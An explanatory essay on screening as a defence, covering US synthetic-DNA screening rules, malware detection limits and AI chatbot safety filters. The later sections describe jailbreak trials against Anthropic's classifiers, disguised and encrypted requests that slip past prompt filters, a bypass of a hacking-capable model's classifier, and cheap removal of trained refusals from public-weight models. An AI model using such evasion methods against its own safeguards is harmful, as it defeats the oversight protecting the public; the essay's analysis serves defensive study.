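The earlier framework, from April 2024, required anyone who received federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met baseline standards. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the older rules in more detail.

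| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest order that suppliers must screen | 200 nucleotides, with a planned reduction to 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the screening software |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
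| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their own purchasing and makes the policy easier to enforce than one that relied on catching individual buyers.

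The requirement for benchtop machines resembles the one that New York plans for 3D printers and has a similar weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the requirement covers only new machines, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a future administration can revise the policy.

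The largest gap in the US screening requirement is that it doesn't cover private buyers. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework*. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in the Senate and the House, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend the requirement beyond federally funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to merge them.

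Major American DNA manufacturers support a law requiring the whole market to screen orders, because screening is an expense that less careful competitors avoid. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they signed an open letter for mandatory screening along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The companies asking for this law have the most to lose from a disaster. Photocopier makers had a weaker incentive to detect banknotes, but they cooperated without a law.

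### The EU, the UK and the suppliers that don't screen

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general law in force that requires suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026), but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the bill before it becomes law. The UK government's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that US rules may spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign companies that want American customers will have to comply.

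*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBBIS survey of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. The true share may be higher, because a company can screen without announcing it. The survey also counts tiny firms and market leaders equally, so it doesn't show what share of orders goes unchecked. About 34% of suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which calls for the two governments to discuss screening in their AI talks.

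Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, aims by 2030 for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a person ordering a hazardous sequence from a random supplier would be stopped about 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. People who know which suppliers don't screen could avoid being stopped by ordering from them.

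For that reason, Sentinel also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This partly conflicts with the new US policy, under which honest buyers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. They are already starting a programme on other points of control, including contract laboratories and physical biological materials.

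## Malicious software

Antivirus companies, unlike DNA suppliers, face attackers every day. Malicious software, or malware, is written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking a user's files for ransom. A virus is a kind of malware that copies itself into other programs. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wrote one in eight hours as an experiment. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that he gained full control of a shared computer in under an hour in each of five authorised tests. The administrators then banned further experiments.

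The contest between people who edit malware to escape detection and those who try to detect it is older than the ones over banknotes and abuse images. It has lasted partly because both sides can act cheaply. An attacker can buy the same antivirus product as everyone else and study it in private, and its maker can send every customer an update over the internet. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, describes attackers adapting their programs as defenders update their systems.

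### Signatures, behaviour and machine learning

An antivirus signature is a pattern of bytes from a known malicious file. Antivirus software flags any file that contains the pattern, which is a form of catalogue matching. The pattern has to be long enough to be distinctive. Spinellis (2002) points out that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given 4-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion possible starting positions on the disk, so each pattern would appear about four times by chance. A 16-byte pattern would almost never appear by chance.

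A behaviour detector monitors what a program does when it runs, either on the user's computer or in a sandbox, which is an isolated test machine. Harmful programs are hard to detect this way because they mostly use ordinary operations. A backup program reads and rewrites thousands of files, and so does a program that locks them for ransom. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program that runs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, because it writes a changed copy of itself into another program.

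A machine-learning detector turns each file into a list of numbers, such as its size and how often certain pieces of text appear in it, and learns from labelled examples which combinations are typical of malware. Most products combine machine learning with other methods. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files, use signatures, machine learning and heuristics, which are rules about suspicious traits.

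### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose D is a perfect detector. Given any program, D always finishes and returns "virus" if the program infects other programs and "not a virus" if it doesn't.
2. Write a program V that runs D on V itself and then does the opposite of what D returned. If D returns "virus", V stops without infecting anything. If D returns "not a virus", V infects another program.
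3. If D returns "virus", V infects nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", V infects a program, so D is wrong again.
5. D was supposed to be right about every program, so D can't exist.

The argument has a small gap that Franz Steinparz pointed out in a note, according to *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur. If D infected programs whenever it ran, V would be a virus because it runs D, and "virus" would be the right answer for V. The proof therefore covers only detectors that are not viruses themselves.

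Cohen later closed the gap with a different proof, based on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans gives an easy-to-follow version of the proof in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. For any program P, one can build a larger program that runs P and then infects a file. The larger program redirects all of P's file changes to a temporary copy, so P can't infect anything itself. The larger program is then a virus if and only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same method works for almost any question about what a program will do, so a narrower or broader definition of malware would not avoid the result.

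### A virus that no error-free detector catches

Cohen showed that no detector works for all viruses, but his result leaves open whether each virus has a perfect detector of its own. David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that some viruses have no such detector. As Selçuk and colleagues explain, the proof uses a hypothetical virus that changes its own code. Part of the code is a test that the virus runs on itself, and the virus spreads only if the test returns "not a virus". That part can become any program, so for every proposed detector C, some version of the virus uses C as its test, and C gives the wrong answer for that version.

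If the detector C flags that version, the version doesn't spread, so C has produced a false positive. If C passes it, the version spreads, so C has missed a virus. The argument still works if the detector only has to catch this one virus, may return any answer for other viruses, and must never flag a harmless program. Even someone who had a sample of the virus and understood it completely could not write an error-free detector for it.

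### What the proofs rule out

The proofs show that no detector can classify every possible program correctly, but they don't limit how low a detector's error rate can be on the programs people use.

| Task | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| Decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus | No |
| Catch every version of Chess and White's virus and flag nothing harmless | No |
| Identify every version of a known, self-changing virus of limited length, without error | Yes, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case |
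| Find a fixed pattern from a known virus in a file | Yes, quickly |
| Catch most malware, with some errors | Yes |

Spinellis proved that reliably identifying a mutating virus of bounded length is NP-complete. A method that did this quickly in every case could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. His hypothetical virus carries a logical formula with N variables, each true or false. Every time the virus copies itself, it tries one combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To determine whether a version that records a success could descend from the original, a detector has to find out whether any of the 2ᴺ combinations works, and 50 variables give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

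A less exact detector could flag every program that contains the formula and the copying code, regardless of its record. This would be fast, and its only false positives would be versions that could never have arisen. Spinellis thinks that users would accept such a "good-enough" detector. A similar approach could work for Chess and White's virus, since few people would mind if a product also blocked the versions that don't spread.

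Evans also notes that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in principle run a program until the whole memory returned to an earlier state, which would show that the program never finishes. But even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this exception has no practical use.

A detector can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes giving no verdict. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that compares programs with templates of harmful behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". It caught all 14 variants of two email worms but missed all seven variants of a third because of a limitation in the prototype. It correctly classified 97.78% of a set of harmless programs and couldn't analyse the rest. The sample is small by modern standards, but the tool shows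 that a detector for a restricted class can be useful even though the general problem has no solution.

### How learned detectors do on new files

EMBER2024 contains data on 3.2 million Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDF documents that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. To measure how often a detector fails, Joyce and colleagues trained one on the first 52 weeks of data and tested it on the last 12, so the test files were newer than the training files, as they would be in actual use. The detector examines files without running them and adds up the results of 500 small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

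It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a company whose computers hold 50,000 different harmless programs would get 500 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues say that many uses need a rate below 0.1%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that even a fairly small rate can lead users to ignore warnings, including correct ones.

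The 1% false positive rate also depends on a threshold chosen from the detector's results on the test files. An antivirus company has to choose its threshold before new files exist, and the false positive rate on those files may be higher. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that makes this point and recommends fixing thresholds in advance at very low false positive rates.

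Joyce and colleagues then tested two harder groups of malware. One contained 2,709 files from 75 malware families (groups of related programs) that were absent from the training data. The other, the "challenge set", contained 6,315 files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first but several flagged at least 30 days later. They used the same 303,000 harmless files in each test and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are right as the threshold loosens until the detector catches all the malware.

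The score depends on how rare the malware is as well as on how good the detector is. The last column of this table shows what the score would be if the detector caught 94.48% of the malware and flagged 1% of the harmless files in all three groups.

| Malware tested | Malicious files | Precision-recall score | Alarms that would be right if the detector were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new files | 303,000 | 0.997 | 99% |
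| New families | 2,709 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Files that every product first missed | 6,315 | 0.57 | 66% |

Joyce and colleagues conclude that detection clearly gets worse for new families. That is plausible, but the lower score may largely reflect the smaller number of malicious files. The result for the challenge set is much more convincing, because its score is far lower than the score for new families even though it contains more than twice as many malicious files. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare malicious files are, also fell from above 0.99 to 0.954. This means a random harmless file outscored a random malicious one more than four times as often as before.

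Scores for single file types are less reliable. A detector trained only on Android apps scored 0.24 on the 256 Android files in the challenge set, while one trained on all file types scored 0.76 on the same files.

Joyce and colleagues' labelling probably makes the results look too good. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, counted it as harmless if none did after a second scan, and discarded the rest. Malware that every product still missed would have gone into the harmless group. The challenge files also came from all 64 weeks, so the detector had trained on many files from the same period.

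### Decay over time

Malware changes over time, so a detector's training data gradually becomes less representative of new malware, a problem called concept drift. Joyce and colleagues found little sign of it, but their test covered only 12 weeks. They dated each file by its first appearance on VirusTotal because the creation date of malware is usually unknown.

Detectors can lose as much accuracy on data from a new source as they do over time. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one mixture of files did substantially worse on a different collection. Adding that collection to the training data made them worse on yet another one. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that detectors trained on recordings of programs running in sandboxes "degrade severely" on users' own computers. Training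 on data from real computers helped, but the detectors still did far worse than earlier tests had suggested. This weakens the case for relying on behaviour to catch what other methods miss.

The usual remedy is to have experts label new files and then retrain the detector, which *Trident* describes as effective but slow and expensive. Knowing when to retrain can also be hard. The most common way to notice drift is to watch the error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that the correct labels this requires usually arrive late. Some detectors instead withhold a verdict when their confidence is low, according to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026). This prevents some errors, but someone has to examine the undecided files.

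### Why having to work is a weak constraint

Malware is harder to alter than a photograph because the edited program must still run, but this helps detectors less than one might expect. A printed gun part has to keep nearly the same working surfaces, while a program can do the same job with different instructions. For example, two programmers who each write a program to sort a list of names will produce different instructions that put the names in the same order.

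Cohen also proved that no general procedure can determine whether two versions of a program are equivalent. This hurts the defender more than the attacker, because an antivirus product has to classify every file it scans, while an attacker needs only one working version and can test it by running it.

The actions a malicious program must eventually take are harder for its author to change. Ransomware has to lock files at some point, and a password-stealing program has to send the passwords somewhere. A product that blocks those actions doesn't need to recognise the program.

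### Updates, reputation, isolation and signed software

Antivirus companies accept that they will miss some new malware, and they try to shorten the delay before they detect it. If a new malicious file reaches 1,000 computers a day, a signature that arrives after two days leaves 2,000 computers exposed, and one that arrives after 30 days leaves 30,000. Every file in the challenge set eventually had several detections, which shows that the products do catch up, but the set can't show how many files they never caught.

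File reputation is based on facts such as how many computers have a file and how long it has been in circulation. An edited copy of known malware may match no signature, but it is suspicious because nobody has seen it before. In 1984, Cohen similarly suggested watching for events that are rare in normal use and recording which users had affected each file. However, a small developer's new program is just as unfamiliar, so a product that blocks every rare file will block a lot of legitimate software.

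Isolation limits the damage a program can do, without anyone having to decide whether the program is malicious. For example, Evans's trick of redirecting file changes to a temporary copy would stop a virus from infecting anything permanently. It would also stop a word processor from saving a letter, so a practical system has to permit some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches a program and interrupts harmful actions couldn't be perfect, but it is hard to define harmful actions in a way that excludes useful ones. Cohen considered complete isolation the only provably safe policy, but unacceptable for people who want to benefit from one another's work.

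Signed software lets a computer check for approved programs instead of searching for malicious ones. A developer attaches a digital signature, a code that lets a computer confirm who published the program and that nobody has changed it since. An organisation can then allow only programs from publishers it trusts. Spinellis describes an older version of the idea, which compares the programs on a computer with checksums of known-good copies. He notes that it requires a clean computer to start with and can't assess software of unknown origin. A digital signature has a related limit, because it identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the program is harmless.

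Using several products of the same kind adds less protection than it seems to. If 70 products each had an independent 50% chance of missing a file, all of them would miss it about once in 10²¹ files. Joyce and colleagues found thousands of files that all of roughly 70 products had missed, so the products' errors must be strongly related, perhaps because companies share data and license one another's software. A different kind of defense, such as a rule that only signed programs may run, can still stop a file that every scanner has missed.

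## Filters on what chatbots are asked and what they answer

People can ask a chatbot for the same thing in entirely different words, just as two programs can do the same job with different instructions. This makes harmful requests, like malware, hard to recognise. To stop a language model, a neural network that produces text, from helping someone build a weapon, companies that run chatbots first train the model to refuse. Some users get around this training with jailbreaks, ways of prompting that make the model answer anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested.

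Several developers have therefore added separate classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier has only one task, and the developer can retrain it without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built for its Claude models to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without training needs detailed and reliable answers at nearly every step of making a weapon, because they can't spot a wrong answer.

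Suppose a project has N steps and the user has a 0.6 probability of getting a good answer to each. In the trial described below, the most successful attacker got good answers to that share of the test questions. The chance of getting good answers to all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also counts partial answers, and present it only as an illustration. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so it doesn't apply to someone who finds a universal jailbreak and can reuse it at every step.

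### Endless wordings and shared subjects

A chatbot filter has to recognise meaning, including in sentences that nobody has written before. A list of forbidden questions would be nearly useless, because people can reword a question more freely than they can alter a gun part, which still has to fit, or a protein, which still has to fold. A reworded question only has to be one the model can interpret, and the model can process dozens of languages as well as slang and technical jargon.

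Harmless and harmful questions also overlap. Anthropic's example rules for chemistry permit listing common medications and explaining the properties of household chemicals, and forbid help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. Many questions fall between these two groups, such as a nurse asking how a poison acts on the body. The overlap is greater in cybersecurity, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both start by asking where it is.

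### Classifiers trained from written rules

Real examples of people asking for help with weapons are rare and dangerous to collect, so Anthropic generates its own:

1. The researchers write rules, which they call a constitution, that name the permitted and restricted kinds of content.
2. A language model without training in refusal writes questions of every kind and answers to them.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known styles of jailbreak, and a language model invents further attacks.
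4. The researchers add harmless material and train one classifier on questions and another on answers.

When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples.

The answer classifier has to work before the answer is complete, because chatbots display text as they produce it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the chance that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold. It can't undo a stop, so the number that matters after t tokens is the highest estimate so far:

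max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

A harmless 500-token answer with an average estimate of 0.02 would still be cut off if one token scored 0.9 and the threshold were 0.8. Later in training, the researchers therefore gradually shift the penalty from each estimate to the highest estimate so far in the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading more than any weakness in the classifiers. One that looked like a complete success depended on a software fault that let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the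 answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the human trial is weak evidence about how well a usable filter would work. Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, trained on more examples of permitted content, and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

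That increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as not statistically significant. The sample was too small to measure the increase precisely, and the result doesn't show that users are unaffected. At 10 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38% would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day. The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of attacks, including some kinds that were absent from the training data, but attackers had no chance to adjust their attempts in response to the classifier's decisions.

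In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over seven days trying to get a chatbot protected by Anthropic's classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attempts for five days, but four people then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

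### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had beaten the first system mainly by disguising requests or answers so that a classifier reading only one side of the conversation found nothing harmful. Two such disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, where guessing gives about 25%. Because the two drops differed, the researchers worry that someone may find a disguise that does less damage.

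One remedy was a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so a check that needed less compute ran first. This first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags only go to the better classifier.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

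| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

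The cost savings are large and easy to believe, but the evidence for greater robustness is thinner. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps.

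Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the first system in the paper's table, the drop is about a third, and two other systems refused less often than the final one. Still, 0.05% is low for category recognition. At that rate, if one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt and the filter caught 95% of those, about one in 54 alarms would be correct.

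No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but testers in the prize programme made only about a third as many attempts on it as on the third system. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Reading the model's internal state

The probe in the final system is a linear detector, like the simple one used earlier to explain altered pictures. It reads activations, the numbers that the chatbot's network computes as it processes the conversation, and computes a score, zₜ, for each token t. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. By an estimate for two of Google's Gemma models, it needs about 21,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate classifier.

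Training the probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving the penalty at token t the weight

exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

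Scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. Low scores at a harmless beginning therefore hardly count, while a high score in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty. The researchers also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the filter.

On about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, a kind of variety that 70 similar antivirus products lacked. Anthropic also considers a model's internal activity harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible when the attacker has no copy of the model, but detectors that read the inner layers of image classifiers failed against attackers who had a copy.

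### Cybersecurity filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

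Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

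OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses training, classifiers and later review of suspicious activity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. These figures count the model's own refusals. *Safety overview* (2026) says OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Neither announcement gives detection or false positive rates for the classifiers, though OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

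In outside tests by AISI, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours and a new method on another released six months later. AISI found much less progress in other subjects and at some other developers. It also found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and it attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

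### Why a weaker filter can't catch everything

A filter usually has to be much cheaper than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this leaves a gap, provided that a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle exists. Such a puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve, however many computers the solver uses. One version asks for

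r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker chose n by multiplying two secret primes, and those primes give a shortcut.

If n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 3 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 3 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time. This gives 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. The maker knows that the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 4 after division by 77. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the maker still finishes almost at once.

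In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. Encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it to replace the random choices between words that a program makes when it writes ordinary prompts. The model recovers the encrypted text from the words of the resulting prompt, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

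A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues argue that anyone who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. They also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key, where even a much more powerful filter fails.

Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the theorem shows that some undetectable cases exist, but not how common they are. Ball and colleagues built the model in the proof specifically for it and accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. AISI describes a more ordinary form of the same gap, in which a capable model understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

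The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out filtering answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on answer filters. It holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but only where harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They accept that an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Weapon instructions in plain words are closer to this easy case, though it may still take an expert to tell useful instructions from general chemistry.

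The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the model's activations, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. To follow a hidden request, a model has to unlock and process it, so a probe of the model's activations might detect a request that a prompt filter cannot, but nobody has proved that it would.

### What a hosted service adds

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every question passes through them, so the company can limit how many each account asks. This makes jailbreaks harder to find, because finding one usually takes many failed attempts. Participants in Anthropic's public trial held over 300,000 chats, an average of almost 900 each. On a live service, the company could also investigate an account that kept triggering the classifiers.

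Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, which is why Apple planned to wait for several matches. If a filter flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and 90% of attempted attacks, an ordinary user with 1,000 exchanges can expect half a flag, and an attacker who makes 20 attempts can expect 18. But a toxicologist or security researcher will trigger the filter repeatedly for legitimate reasons, so a person still has to review the account. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts, which makes counting flags less useful unless the company can link the accounts.

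OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors more of their past conversation. It is also opening Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people who do defensive work. DNA suppliers similarly check the customer as well as the sequence.

The company can also replace a filter on its servers without users installing anything. In principle this could take hours. Both companies describe round-the-clock teams for urgent reports, although Anthropic was still setting up its team in June 2026. The Fable 5 repair, which included government testing, took up to 18 days.

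### Models with public weights

A developer loses all these advantages when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its answers. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, where nobody limits their questions or monitors their account. They can leave out the classifiers, and AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have.

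One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI sees early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

Public models also limit what filters on hosted models can achieve. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so abilities that only a few filtered services have today will later be available without filters. AISI argues that filters are useful because they delay this, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.
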